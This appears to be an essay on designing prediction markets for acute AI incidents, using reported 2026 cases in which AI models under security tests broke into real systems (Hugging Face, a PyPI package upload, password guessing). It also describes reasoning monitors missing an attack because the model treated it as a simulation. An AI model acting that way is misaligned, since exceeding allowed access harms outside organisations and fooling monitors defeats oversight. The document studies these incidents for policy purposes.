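Investors were slow to react to a different AI surprise, even though all the evidence was public. On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 for anyone to download. The model roughly matched OpenAI's best public reasoning model on several tests. A month earlier, DeepSeek had reported that the final training run of R1's underlying model cost only about $5.6 million.

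If good models needed so little computing, Nvidia might sell fewer of the chips used to train them. Yet Nvidia's shares rose on the first two trading days after the release, helped by news of a $500 billion U.S. data center project. Over the following weekend, DeepSeek's app climbed to the top of Apple's U.S. download chart. On Monday, January 27, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, reducing its market value by almost $600 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company up to that time.

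Nvidia's share price fell seven days after DeepSeek released R1 and a month after it published the cost figure. Investors may have needed the time to test the model, or they may have sold once they saw everyone else talking about it. The fall is also hard to interpret, because Nvidia regained about 9% the next day and some investors argued that cheaper AI would increase demand for chips. An official who wanted to know whether a Chinese laboratory had caught up could have learned more from running R1 than from watching Nvidia's share price.

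### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026 several companies disclosed that AI models under test had broken into real computer systems outside the test. OpenAI's case is the best documented. The company was running ExploitGym, a set of roughly 900 tests of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Some of the models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data, to look for the answers. OpenAI (2026) called the break-in "unprecedented" when it disclosed its models' role. Its technical report, published in August, gives the dates.

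| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 26 | AI agents have reached the internet through a flaw in an internal software store, and a team at OpenAI notices some of this around the same time |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | Responders find that someone has taken administrator-level control of the store, and take it offline |
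| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unidentified AI agent |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected its data |
| July 19 | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| July 20 | OpenAI links its models to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
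| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its models' role |

When OpenAI asked Hugging Face about the attack on July 17, it did not know that its own models had carried it out. Different staff had seen parts of the problem since May, but OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp how important it was that the agents were communicating with one another. It concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. By OpenAI's dates, it took nine days to tell Hugging Face, not the ten reported in the Tom's Hardware headline, and for nearly all of that time it did not know its models were responsible.

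OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what it found in 141,006 test runs. The tests asked Claude models to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's machines. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open.

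Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target and obtained several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package in the hour or so before PyPI's security systems removed it. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it identified the company as real.

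Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January, that its first search had missed, and disclosed it on September 9, according to Infosecurity Magazine. In the meantime, Britain's AI Security Institute had reported an incident in its own tests, and Meta had disclosed a similar one. Google then confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two (Willison, 2026).

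| Case | First break-in | Developer finds out | Developer discloses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | July 11 | July 20 | July 21 |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | April | July 24 | July 30 |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | September 9 |
| Google, three companies | May | date not public | September |

Most of the known delay came before the developer found out. Anthropic took up to about three months to notice its first three incidents, then disclosed them six days later. The victims weren't a reliable source of early news either, since the two companies that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not detected the intrusions.

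Anthropic has since tested new monitors on these cases. The monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behavior. But those that review a model's written reasoning afterward would have missed the PyPI attack, because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to treat the episode as a simulation. A person relying on these after-the-fact monitors would have had no private knowledge of the attack to trade on.

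### Could insiders have moved a price?

Wired reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for trading on confidential information in prediction markets, including Polymarket. It also cited an analysis by the data firm Unusual Whales, which flagged 77 suspicious positions on OpenAI events across 60 accounts. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new accounts bet about $309,000 on the correct outcome. Two days after Altman's dismissal, another new account bet on his return and made more than $16,000.

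As with the bets on military strikes, a search for suspicious winners will also find some who were just lucky. Product launches give insiders a much better opportunity than accidents do, because many employees may know a launch date for weeks and exchanges often list contracts on it. Nobody at OpenAI knew before July 20 that its models had attacked Hugging Face, so staff had about a day to trade on that knowledge. Hugging Face's staff knew earlier that an AI agent had attacked them, but not whose it was.

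Anthropic's staff had six days, from July 24 to July 30, when they could have traded on their secret. A contract on whether *any* leading company's model had broken into an outside system should already have been near a dollar after OpenAI's announcement, so only a contract that named Anthropic could have reflected the new information. That contract would also have needed enough traders. In the earlier example, where one trader in fifty had inside information, purchases had to outnumber sales by 35 to lift the price from 0.20 past 0.50. Some Manifold markets on AI incidents have fewer than 35 traders in total.

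Stock prices could not supply the missing information. OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face had no publicly traded shares in July. Google's parent company did, but it is so large that the likely cost of three small break-ins would move its share price less than an ordinary day's trading does.

### The legal deadlines

Laws on AI incidents set a deadline for telling the authorities, and the clock generally starts when the developer finds out.

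| Rules | Deadline |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred |
| European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |

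(The EU's AI Act itself requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code, which companies sign voluntarily, supplies the numbers.)

If the EU code's five-day limit had applied to Anthropic's first three incidents, the company would have had to file an initial report by July 29, one day before the public announcement. The limit would not have shortened the months in which nobody noticed the incidents, because it starts at discovery. Such a deadline can even discourage companies from searching thoroughly, since they only have to report what they find.

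A report to an authority might not reach traders either. California exempts these reports from its public records law and plans to publish only anonymized annual summaries. The state also defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the break-in at Hugging Face would not qualify on that ground. A model's deception of its developer can qualify without an injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

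Members of Congress have had to ask Anthropic for basic facts about incidents, and traders had no better way to learn them. In an August 10 letter published by Rep. Casar's office, they asked how often Anthropic's internally deployed models had gone beyond their permitted environment in the past year, and how many of those events the company had disclosed to the authorities, the victims or the public. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office complained that Anthropic had not said whether anyone saw unusual network traffic before July 23.

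### The questions forecasters had

Forecasters had anticipated this type of event years in advance. Metaculus had asked whether an AI system would be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access to another computer system before 2033. In April 2025, Manifold's copy of the question, *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access*, stood at 88%.

That forecast was useful for deciding whether to prepare, but it gave almost no information about when the event would come. Spread evenly over the period to the end of 2032, 88% is about half a percent a week, which implies a 30% chance of a first report by late July 2026. Metaculus also asked the same question with a deadline at the end of 2024. 29 forecasters gave it 5%, and it resolved No. A series of such questions with monthly deadlines would have shown when forecasters expected the event, but the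 2024 question was open for only one day.

Other questions had thresholds that the 2026 break-ins would probably not have met.

| Manifold question | Price | Traders | Why the break-ins might not count |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* causing over $100 million in damage in 2026? | 25% in May 2026 | 26 | No published damage near that amount |
| *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* or 100 deaths by the end of 2026? | 25% in October 2025 | 71 | As above |
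| *Will an AI system autonomously access restricted high-risk systems or data* by the end of 2045? | 61% | 3 | Requires a "deployed" system and an official description as serious |

The billion-dollar question has several deadlines, with prices rising from 8% for 2025 to 71% for 2030. In October 2025, less than three months of the year remained, yet the implied chance of 8% was nearly half the 17% for the whole of 2026. It is more likely that traders were unsure whether an earlier event in 2025 already counted than that they thought the danger was greatest immediately. If they were unsure, the price partly reflected their forecasts of how Manifold's question-writer would classify past events.

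Only one forecasting question about the July break-ins themselves seems to exist, and it became available only after the event. In early September, 14 forecasters on Metaculus put the chance at 7% that it would be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July incident had taken any of OpenAI's model weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who had them could run the model outside OpenAI's control. An official would very much want to know whether they were taken, but the question covers only a *confirmed* theft. If OpenAI or someone else would confirm half of such thefts by the deadline, the 7% forecast implies a 14% chance that the weights were taken.

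A Manifold market on the theft of a leading company's weights has the same weakness, since it settles as Yes only if the company announces the theft. One trader, apparently a bot, said it bet on No partly because companies have "every incentive to downplay or not disclose breaches". The price therefore depends on a company's openness as well as its security.

Outside researchers can sometimes supply the evidence instead. Manifold's *Will a clawdbot have been proven to have exfiltrated* was a market on whether a widely available AI agent would be proven to have sent out data without instruction. Published security research counted as proof, and 45 traders had priced it at 67% in February 2026. The question worked because anyone could run and examine the agent, which outsiders can't do with a model that exists only inside a company.

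Polymarket lists contracts on one easily counted AI problem, the number of days in a month when ChatGPT has an outage. The contracts are settled using OpenAI's own status page. Even so, the contract on exactly three outage days in June 2026 drew only 31 traders and $455, according to Struct.

### Counting incidents and judging how bad they are

Epidemic forecasters had daily case counts, however flawed, but AI incidents have no equivalent, partly because nobody has agreed what to count. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Britain's AI Security Institute as saying that it ran one challenge 122 times, and that in ten runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. Agents took 19 such actions in all, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. These could be counted as one incident, ten or 19. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment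 and security efforts* (2026) adds that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a count limited to escapes would include none of these actions.

Public databases can also count one event twice. The OECD's AI incident monitor, which relies partly on AI-written news summaries, lists *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) and *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) as separate entries for the same break-in. The second entry dates the break-in to July 22, the day after OpenAI disclosed it and more than a week after it happened. A contract on the number of incidents in the database that week could have paid the wrong traders.

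Incident counts for past months can also change as investigators find more cases. Anthropic discovered its fourth incident, from January, only in August, while gathering records for an outside review. It then widened its search to about 481 million records and found no further cases of similar or worse severity. A monthly count for January would have been wrong until at least August. In an acute emergency, officials might see a flat count and conclude that the problem was contained when investigators had not yet searched the other records.

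People also disagree about what the incidents mean. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* says the argument that OpenAI had merely botched its test environment misses the point, because the models still pursued their task in a way nobody wanted. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes a scale from Level 0 (normal operation) to Level 5 (a fundamental compromise of control). A contract could be based on such a scale only if traders could predict who would choose the level and on what evidence.

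Anthropic changed its assessment within six weeks. In July it described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning the models had mostly misunderstood where they were. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic says it should not have relied so heavily on what the models had written about their beliefs. Its researchers had rerun parts of the PyPI attack with stronger hints that the internet was real. Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it generally carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behavior to recklessness and biased reasoning.

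The new account is better supported than the old one, although Anthropic was still investigating its own models and METR, an independent evaluation group, had not yet reported. A contract on whether the incidents involved misaligned AI would probably have settled as No if the exchange had relied on Anthropic's July statement, and as Yes if it had waited until September.

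## Designing a market for an acute AI incident

A market for AI emergencies should not depend on how a developer explains its model's behavior, because that explanation can change within weeks, as Anthropic's did. In past crises, questions opened late, market makers withdrew when people most wanted to trade, and insiders' purchases gave outsiders little warning. A design has to address these faults too. Most of them have a remedy, but some of the remedies conflict.

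### Writing the question before the incident

In November 2026 Kalshi was preparing a faster way to list questions. *Kalshi Eyes On-Demand Prediction Markets For Concerts, Weather, And Maybe Flights* (Gouker, 2026) describes documentation for "on-request" markets, in which a user requests a contract that does not exist yet and then asks market makers to price it. The documentation covered the weather at a chosen place and time, and whether a particular concert would go ahead. A page on single flights appeared and was removed the same day. By the end of the month users could request weather contracts for areas as small as a square kilometer (CDC Gaming, 2026, *Kalshi goes hyperlocal with on-demand weather and concert cancellation trades*). Kalshi was also offering consumers weather and concert contracts that resemble insurance (Gouker, 2026, *Kalshi Quietly Enters The Consumer ‘Insurance’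 Business With Kalshi Cover*).

These contracts are quick to create because each one is a standard form with the blanks filled in. An AI incident contract could use the same method, with blanks for the developer, the severity and the deadline. But nobody publishes a forecast for AI systems comparable to the weather forecasts a market maker can use to price rain. A request made in the first hour of an emergency might therefore attract no offers. It would be safer to keep a set of questions open at all times and pay for their liquidity in advance.

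The sample contract below is for a Level 2 incident, the middle of three levels.

| Term | Wording |
|---|---|
| Title | Will an AI system from [developer] act against ten or more outside organizations by [deadline] without anyone intending it? |
| Event | The system enters, changes or disrupts computers belonging to at least ten organizations other than the developer. They did not give permission, and no person intended the system to act against them. |
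| Levels | Level 1 requires one organization. Level 2 requires ten. Level 3 requires 100, or an interruption of at least an hour to a hospital or to a power, water or payment service. |
| Deadlines | 3, 7, 30, 90 and 365 days ahead, with new contracts opening daily. The event must happen by the deadline, but the evidence may appear later. |
| Evidence | A signed statement by the developer or the affected organizations, a public finding by a national cybersecurity agency or AI safety institute, or a technical report that a second independent firm has confirmed. Anonymous posts and AI-written summaries do not count. |
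| Provisional share | Pays according to a ruling 48 hours after the first qualifying evidence, or 48 hours after the deadline if there is none. The exchange does not revise it. |
| Final share | Pays 180 days after the deadline, or earlier if nobody disputes that the event happened. |
| Fallback | If the sources conflict, or do not address intention, five examiners named before listing choose the more likely answer and publish their reasons. They have 48 hours for the provisional ruling and 14 days for the final one. |
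| Barred traders | Staff and contractors of the developer and of affected organizations, incident responders, officials who receive confidential reports, the examiners, anyone these people have told, and AI agents built on the developer's models. |
| Limit | 85,000 shares for each verified person. |

The 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models would all have met Level 1. The clause on intention matters because Anthropic had told its models to attack a fictional company, though nobody had intended an attack on a real one. A contract that required the AI to act "without instructions" would have led to a dispute. The package that Mythos 5 uploaded ran on fifteen real systems, which would have met Level 2 only if they belonged to at least ten organizations. The levels count organizations because investigators can usually count victims sooner than they can estimate damage in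 dollars.

The 180-day wait is also based on the 2026 record. If the deadline had fallen just after each break-in, 180 days would have been long enough for every incident to be disclosed except Anthropic's January one, which wasn't disclosed until September. But a wait that long ties up traders' money. If savings accounts paid 2% over the 180 days, that alone could keep the price of an impossible event near 0.02, so the exchange would have to pay interest on the money it holds.

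Readers can use the gap between the two share prices to estimate the chance of an incident that stays secret past the deadline. If the provisional share trades at 0.03 and the final share at 0.08, traders see at least a 5% chance that an incident will happen by the deadline and become public only later. Both shares still carry the settlement risk that distorted other contracts, but the examiners can't answer "undecided", and traders know in advance who the examiners are.

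### Paying someone to keep trading

Hanson's market scoring rule replaces the human market maker with a formula. A sponsor, such as a foundation or a government agency, provides the money, and a program uses the formula to quote a price for any trade at any time. If *q*ᵢ is the number of shares that traders hold on outcome *i*, the program keeps track of

*C* = *b* ln(Σ exp(*q*ᵢ/*b*))

A trader pays the amount by which the purchase raises *C*. The price of the next share on outcome *i* is exp(*q*ᵢ/*b*) divided by the sum of the same expression over all outcomes, so the prices add up to one dollar. The constant *b* sets how much money it takes to move prices.

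Suppose a trader puts the chance of an incident at 30% and the price is 0.01. Each share costs slightly more than the last, and the trader expects to profit by buying until the price reaches 0.30. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), in which AI agents trade under this rule with £1,000 each, notes that this applies to a trader who is indifferent to risk and considers only the current round. An insider who plans to trade again may hold back, as in Kyle's model.

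The sponsor's loss is what it pays out minus what traders paid in. *LOPMM* (2026), a paper on automated market makers, shows that if outcome *i* happens this comes to

loss = *b* ln(closing price of *i* / opening price of *i*)

The closing price can't exceed one dollar, so the sponsor of a market that opens at price *p* can lose at most *b* ln(1/*p*) if the event happens. With *b* at $50,000 and an opening price of 0.01, the limit is about $230,000. If the event doesn't happen, the sponsor can lose at most about $500.

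| Traders push the price from 0.01 to | They pay | Sponsor's loss if the incident happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $2,100 | $80,500 |
| 0.20 | $10,700 | $149,800 |
| 0.50 | $34,200 | $195,600 |
| 0.90 | $114,600 | $225,000 |

If the chance really is 1% and traders always learn the truth before the market closes, the sponsor loses about $2,800 per market on average, much less than the worst case. These limits don't depend on the number of traders. Hanson (2007) writes in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* that estimates from groups cost "no more than individuals".

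A sponsor can also save money by running all the deadlines as one market. If there are twelve monthly deadlines and each month has a 1% chance of an incident, a sponsor running a separate program for each deadline could lose about $1.76 million, because an incident in the first month would make all twelve contracts pay. A single program that treats the twelve months and "no incident" as thirteen possible outcomes could lose at most $230,000. It would also keep the deadline prices consistent, since each would be the sum of the prices for the months before that deadline.

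The main weakness, shown in the first row of the table, is that anyone can raise the price fivefold by spending $2,100, and if the true chance is 1%, the shares they buy are still worth about $800. Doubling *b* would double the cost of causing a false alarm, but also the sponsor's possible loss. A different formula can't avoid this trade-off completely. *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (2012) proves that, for a given worst loss, no market maker can offer more liquidity than another at every price. The sponsor can only choose the prices at which to concentrate it, and an alarm for rare events needs it at low prices.

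#### Changing *b* during a crisis

Human market makers reduce their offers when they suspect that others know more. A sponsor can instead increase the amount on offer by starting a second program at the current price. At 0.20, a second program with the same *b* would add at most $80,500 to the sponsor's loss if the incident is real, and $11,200 if it isn't. A $10,000 purchase would then raise the price from 0.20 to 0.28 instead of 0.35.

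That protects against manipulators but also slows the response to real news. Brahma, Das and Magdon-Ismail (2010) found a similar conflict between adapting to shocks and settling down in quiet periods when they ran live trading experiments for *Comparing Prediction Market Structures, With an Application to Market Making*. They compared Hanson's rule with a program that tries to infer what traders know. The program gave steadier prices and a lower expected loss for the same liquidity, but its losses had no limit, which a sponsor with a fixed budget would find hard to accept.

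The best time to raise *b* is probably just after the first public report. Before then, only a few people may know anything, and a low *b* lets their trades move the price. Afterward, many people read the same news and journalists look up the price, so a manipulator has more to gain. The rules should state the increase in advance, because a sponsor who decides during the incident would seem to be taking a side.

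Trading halts are less useful here than in the stock market, because the program never withdraws its offers. A halt doesn't reduce the sponsor's loss, which depends only on the opening price, the closing price and the outcome, but it does affect who gets the money. If a credible report moves the price from 0.01 to 0.90, traders who read it a few seconds before everyone else could collect up to $225,000. A five-minute pause followed by an auction would share that money among more traders. Trading should otherwise continue, and the display should always show the time of the last trade.

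### What to do about insiders

The developer's staff are the people most likely to know about an AI incident early. An exchange can either ban them from trading or allow it. Officials could also give them a confidential way to report what they know and be paid if they are right.

| | Accuracy | Secrecy | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban insiders | The price reflects only what outsiders know | Staff have less reason to leak | Other traders face less risk of losing to insiders |
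| Allow insiders | The price can move before the announcement | Unusual buying may reveal an investigation | Insiders profit at the expense of the sponsor and other traders |
| Sealed channel | Officials learn early, but the public price does not change | Only the recipients know | No trader loses, but the public waits |

Lux and Sapozhnikov summarize the dispute over the first two options. Some supporters of prediction markets welcome insider trading because it adds information, but too much of it drives other traders away. A subsidized program would keep trading even after they left, and its sponsor would cover the losses. Kalshi and Polymarket have both adopted insider trading rules stricter than the CFTC's.

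U.S. law already bans some of this trading. The CFTC's June proposal, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), says an existing regulation covers anyone who misuses confidential information in breach of a duty to its source. An engineer at the developer clearly owes such a duty. A company that finds an AI agent on its own servers probably doesn't, so the sample contract separately bars such companies from trading. Enforcement should become easier in January 2027, when a new rule will make exchanges collect data on traders' identities (Tupikova, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, 2026). Exchanges can also stop listing contracts whose outcomes insiders control. In a November post that Gouker quotes, Senator Elizabeth Warren said Kalshi was pausing trades on President Trump's public remarks because of insider concerns.

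The sealed channel could pay by the same formula. Hanson (2003) points out in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* that a market scoring rule with few traders works as an ordinary scoring rule, which needs only one forecaster. With *b* at $1,000, an engineer who raised a confidential estimate from 1% to 50% would gain about $3,900 if an incident occurred and lose about $680 if none did. Few employees would risk their own money to report a worry, so officials should cover the loss for reports that include evidence. The amounts are small enough that hardly anyone would cause an incident to collect them.

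For an acute AI incident, the best combination seems to be banning insiders from trading and giving them a sealed channel to officials. The public would lose a possible early signal from insider trades, but the Iran and Maduro contracts suggest that this signal would be weak. Officials would get a description of the problem, which a price can't provide. Neither measure would help when staff see warning signs but don't recognize them, as happened at OpenAI in 2026.

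### When someone profits from the harm

A trader who can cause an incident can buy Yes shares first. Under the sample contract, one person could make about $80,000 by raising the price from 0.01 to 0.05 and then making the event happen. That wouldn't tempt a well-paid engineer, but it might tempt a criminal with access to a customer's account. (The contract excludes deliberate attacks, so the saboteur would also have to make the attack look unintended.)

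Lowering the limit reduces the temptation, but also the information a trader can add to the price. With a limit of 25,000 shares, an honest trader with excellent evidence could raise the price only from 0.010 to 0.016, which nobody would notice. The limit divided by *b* determines how far one trader can move the price. Raising the price from 0.01 to 0.05 takes about 1.65 × *b* shares. If *b* were $10,000, a limit of 16,500 shares would allow that move while keeping the profit to $16,000. But manipulation would be easier, because the move would cost about $400.

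Contracts on how long an emergency lasts are more dangerous. If traders could bet on whether a company would regain control of its system by Friday, a responder who held No shares could profit from working slowly. The exchange shouldn't list such contracts. Contracts on whether a company will disclose an incident by a deadline would also let the company or its staff profit from delaying a statement. The 180-day window removes most of that incentive from the final share, but the provisional share keeps some of it.

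If the developer sponsors the market, an incident could cost the developer up to $230,000. This gives it a small reason both to prevent incidents and to hide them, so a foundation or public agency would be a better sponsor.

#### Payouts after a catastrophe

A contract on a catastrophe may pay when money is of little use, or when the exchange no longer exists. Suppose the event has probability *p*, and a dollar after it is worth only *v* times as much to the trader as a dollar otherwise. The most the trader should pay for a Yes share is

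price = *pv* / (*pv* + 1 − *p*)

If *p* is 20% and *v* is 0.25, the price is about 0.06. If *v* is zero, nobody should pay anything for the contract, however likely the catastrophe is. The scoring rule can't fix this, because its payouts are also in dollars. The sample contract therefore stops at Level 3, where courts and banks would still be working, and officials should ask a panel about anything worse.

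#### AI traders

AI trading programs could help keep prices current overnight, but some of them may run on the model that has failed. A fault that makes the model misjudge its own actions could also make it misjudge the contract. If the developer shut the model down, all the programs running on it would stop trading. A compromised agent with a trading account could also bet on what it was about to do.

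The sample contract bars agents built on the developer's own models. That rule requires a register of the base model behind each automated account, and owners might lie about which model they use. The exchange could also publish a second price that leaves out trades from accounts using a particular base model. If the price is 0.30 with those trades and 0.05 without them, readers would know that it depends largely on agents built on that model.

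### Acting on the price

Officials should decide before an incident which precautions each probability would justify. With invented figures, the break-even probabilities for a Level 2 incident might be:

| Precaution | Cost | Loss it would prevent | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the developer and save its logs | $20,000 | $1 million | 2% |
| Cut the system's access to outside networks for six hours | $2 million | $20 million | 10% |
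| Shut the system down for all customers | $60 million | $150 million | 40% |

A price should not trigger any of these measures automatically. With *b* at $50,000, a prankster could raise the price from 0.01 to 0.02 for about $500 and trigger a $20,000 response. For about $4,800, a rival company could raise it to 0.10 and cut off the developer's customers for six hours. A duty officer could make the phone call based on the price alone, after checking who has traded and how recently. The two expensive measures should also require a panel's forecast and some technical evidence.

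The panel should replace the market when nobody has traded since the latest important news, when a regulator has halted trading, or when the question concerns a catastrophe. The panel needs access to the sealed reports, and its members must not trade. AI forecasters can help the panel, as long as they don't run on the suspected model or copy the market price.

A public price also reaches people who might make things worse. Customers who see it jump may all disconnect at once, which would contain a faulty agent but could interrupt a hospital that relies on it. An intruder or an AI agent with internet access could learn from the price that someone has noticed the break-in. One alternative is a private market where only officials and invited outside traders see the price. It would be harder to manipulate for publicity, but it would have fewer traders and could not warn anyone else. The public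 market seems more useful, as long as confidential reports go only to the panel.

The sample contract limits one kind of feedback from official action. It resolves on whether the system has acted against outside organizations, and an intervention can protect other organizations but can't undo intrusions that have already happened. A Level 1 price would therefore stay high after a successful intervention, whereas the price of a contract on total damage would fall.

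### Contracts on what officials might do

Officials would want to know whether shutting a system down would reduce the damage. An exchange could list two conditional contracts, one on major damage if officials order a shutdown and one on major damage if they don't. It would cancel all trades in the contract whose condition was not met and return the money. The logarithmic version of Hanson's rule suits such contracts because, as he showed, it is the only version that lets people bet on damage given a shutdown without changing the price of a contract on the shutdown itself.

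The two prices still need not show what a shutdown causes. Suppose officials can tell severe incidents from mild ones better than traders can:

| | Severe incidents | Mild incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all incidents | 30% | 70% |
| Officials order a shutdown | 80% | 10% |
| Chance of major damage with a shutdown | 40% | 5% |
| Chance of major damage without one | 60% | 10% |

A shutdown reduces the danger in both kinds of incident. But most shutdowns happen in severe incidents, so accurate traders would price major damage at 0.32 with a shutdown and 0.14 without one. An official who took these prices as the effects of each choice would wrongly leave the system running.

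Publishing what officials know before trading begins would reduce the problem, since traders could then price the incident at hand. Deciding by coin toss whether to shut the system down would solve it, because severe and mild incidents would be equally likely to get a shutdown, and the difference between the prices would measure the shutdown's effect. Nobody should toss a coin in a severe emergency. It might be acceptable for small faults where officials are undecided anyway, but the results might not apply to larger ones.

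### What the law allows

On December 4, 2026, EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* reported that the CFTC had approved a rule on contracts involving unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war or gaming. The agency can block any such contract it finds contrary to the public interest. It expects to block the overwhelming majority of contracts that settle directly on terrorism, assassination or war. The rule takes effect 60 days after official publication.

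Under the CFTC's June proposal, for example, a contract on whether a state-sponsored or politically motivated cyberattack shuts down New York's electricity transmission for more than a day would involve terrorism. A contract on whether a government agency tightens airport screening would not, because it settles on a lawful official act. If a neutrally worded contract could also pay out because of terrorism, war or assassination, its terms would have to exclude those payouts.

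In the sample contract, the words "no person intended" exclude deliberate attacks, but they also make settlement harder because in the first days nobody may know whether a person was behind the system. A person who deliberately breaks into a computer commits a crime, but it is unclear whether the CFTC would treat the same act by an AI system as "unlawful activity" if no human intended it. A U.S. exchange could avoid that question by listing a contract on whether a named agency will issue an emergency order about the system by a certain date, though officials who read the price would then see a forecast of their own behavior.

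In its proposal, the CFTC also considers a contract more likely to be against the public interest if nearly everyone with insight into the event is legally barred from trading. It gives the location of a military attack as an example, and the objection would apply strongly to an accident inside an AI company. The sponsor could reply that customers, security researchers and affected companies' users often see the first signs. The agency also sees less reason for a ban if trading would move to less regulated exchanges abroad.

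The review timetable is another reason to list questions early. According to EconoTimes, a review must begin within 10 days of listing and lasts 90 days, unless the exchange agrees to an extension. If an exchange listed a contract during an emergency, the emergency might end before the review began, and the contract would trade in the meantime without the exchange knowing whether the regulator objected. The review of a standing contract could be finished before an emergency started.

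State law may also limit who can trade. The CFTC has proposed rules to confirm that it alone regulates these markets (Law360, *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*). But the exchanges have recently lost in court, and some states can already enforce their gambling laws against them (Gouker, 2026, *Can Prediction Markets Thread The Needle On State Taxation And Regulation?*).

The European Union has no equivalent single procedure. In 2018 its securities regulator banned firms from selling ordinary investors binary options, which pay a fixed sum or nothing. Most member states adopted their own bans before the EU measure lapsed in 2019. Lux and Sapozhnikov note that some countries elsewhere class prediction markets as betting and restrict or ban them. A sponsor who wanted forecasts from the European public would face fewer legal obstacles with an unpaid forecasting platform.

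### Why monitoring may do more

A market can only combine what people already know or suspect. In the 2026 break-ins, insiders' trades could have given at most one day's warning in OpenAI's case and six days' warning in Anthropic's first three cases, because most of the delay came before the developers understood what had happened. A monitor that detects an intrusion as it happens, as Anthropic's new blocking monitors did in tests, could remove nearly all of that earlier delay.

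Mandatory reporting could recover most of the remaining days without any trading. Unlike a market price, a report can also identify the stolen passwords and the affected servers, so responders know what to disconnect. Reports don't reward anyone for causing harm, and officials can keep them secret while an attacker is still active.

The market would cost little and have a narrow role. On the assumptions above, monthly Level 2 markets on ten developers would cost a sponsor about $340,000 a year on average, plus staff. The same money might pay for one or two security engineers, which would be a better use of it if a developer has no one reviewing its alerts at night. A market becomes more attractive once monitoring exists, because a company can ignore its monitors and reporting laws leave out many incidents. Outsiders who doubt a company's reassurances could bet against them, and customers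 without access to confidential reports could see the resulting price.

### An invented incident, hour by hour

Suppose 1,000 companies use an AI agent to maintain their software. One night, without anyone intending it, the agent begins using passwords it has found in their files to enter their suppliers' systems. Regulators have allowed the sample contract, and the exchange has it open with a deadline seven days away. Every number below is invented, but the costs of moving the price follow from Hanson's rule.

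| Hour | Event | Level 2 price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent enters the first supplier's system | 0.01 |
| 4 | The developer's monitor raises an alert, and an engineer sends a sealed report | 0.01 |
| 9 | Two suppliers describe break-ins online, and traders spend $10,700 on Yes shares | 0.20 |
| 11 | The developer cuts the agent's access to outside networks | 0.12 |
| 14 | A forged screenshot shows the agent inside a hospital's systems | 0.15 |
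| 17 | The developer shuts the model down for all customers | 0.15, with no trades for three hours |
| 22 | The developer and a cybersecurity agency together name 12 affected organizations | 0.93 |
| 36 | A hacking group says it directed the agent | 0.70 |
| 70 | The examiners issue a provisional Yes | settled |
| 72 | The developer has found 14 affected organizations, and customers begin to reconnect | final share at 0.88 |

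The engineer's sealed report reaches the duty officer five hours before the price moves. In it, the engineer puts the chance of a Level 2 incident at 20%, high enough to justify calling the developer and saving its logs. The price movement at hour 9 is independent evidence that outsiders are worried too. The panel meets, reads the engineer's report and settles on 35%, and officials ask the developer to cut the agent's access to outside networks.

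The price of the Level 2 contract then falls to 0.12. An official looking only at that contract could not tell whether traders think the intervention worked or have decided that the break-ins never happened. But the Level 1 contract is still at 0.95, so traders believe that the agent has entered at least one supplier's system.

At hour 14 the forged screenshot spreads, and someone spends about $4,800 to raise the Level 3 price from 0.01 to 0.10. A panel member calls the hospital, which finds nothing wrong. The panel keeps its Level 3 forecast at 1%, and officials leave the hospital's other systems connected. Within two hours other traders push the price most of the way back to 0.01.

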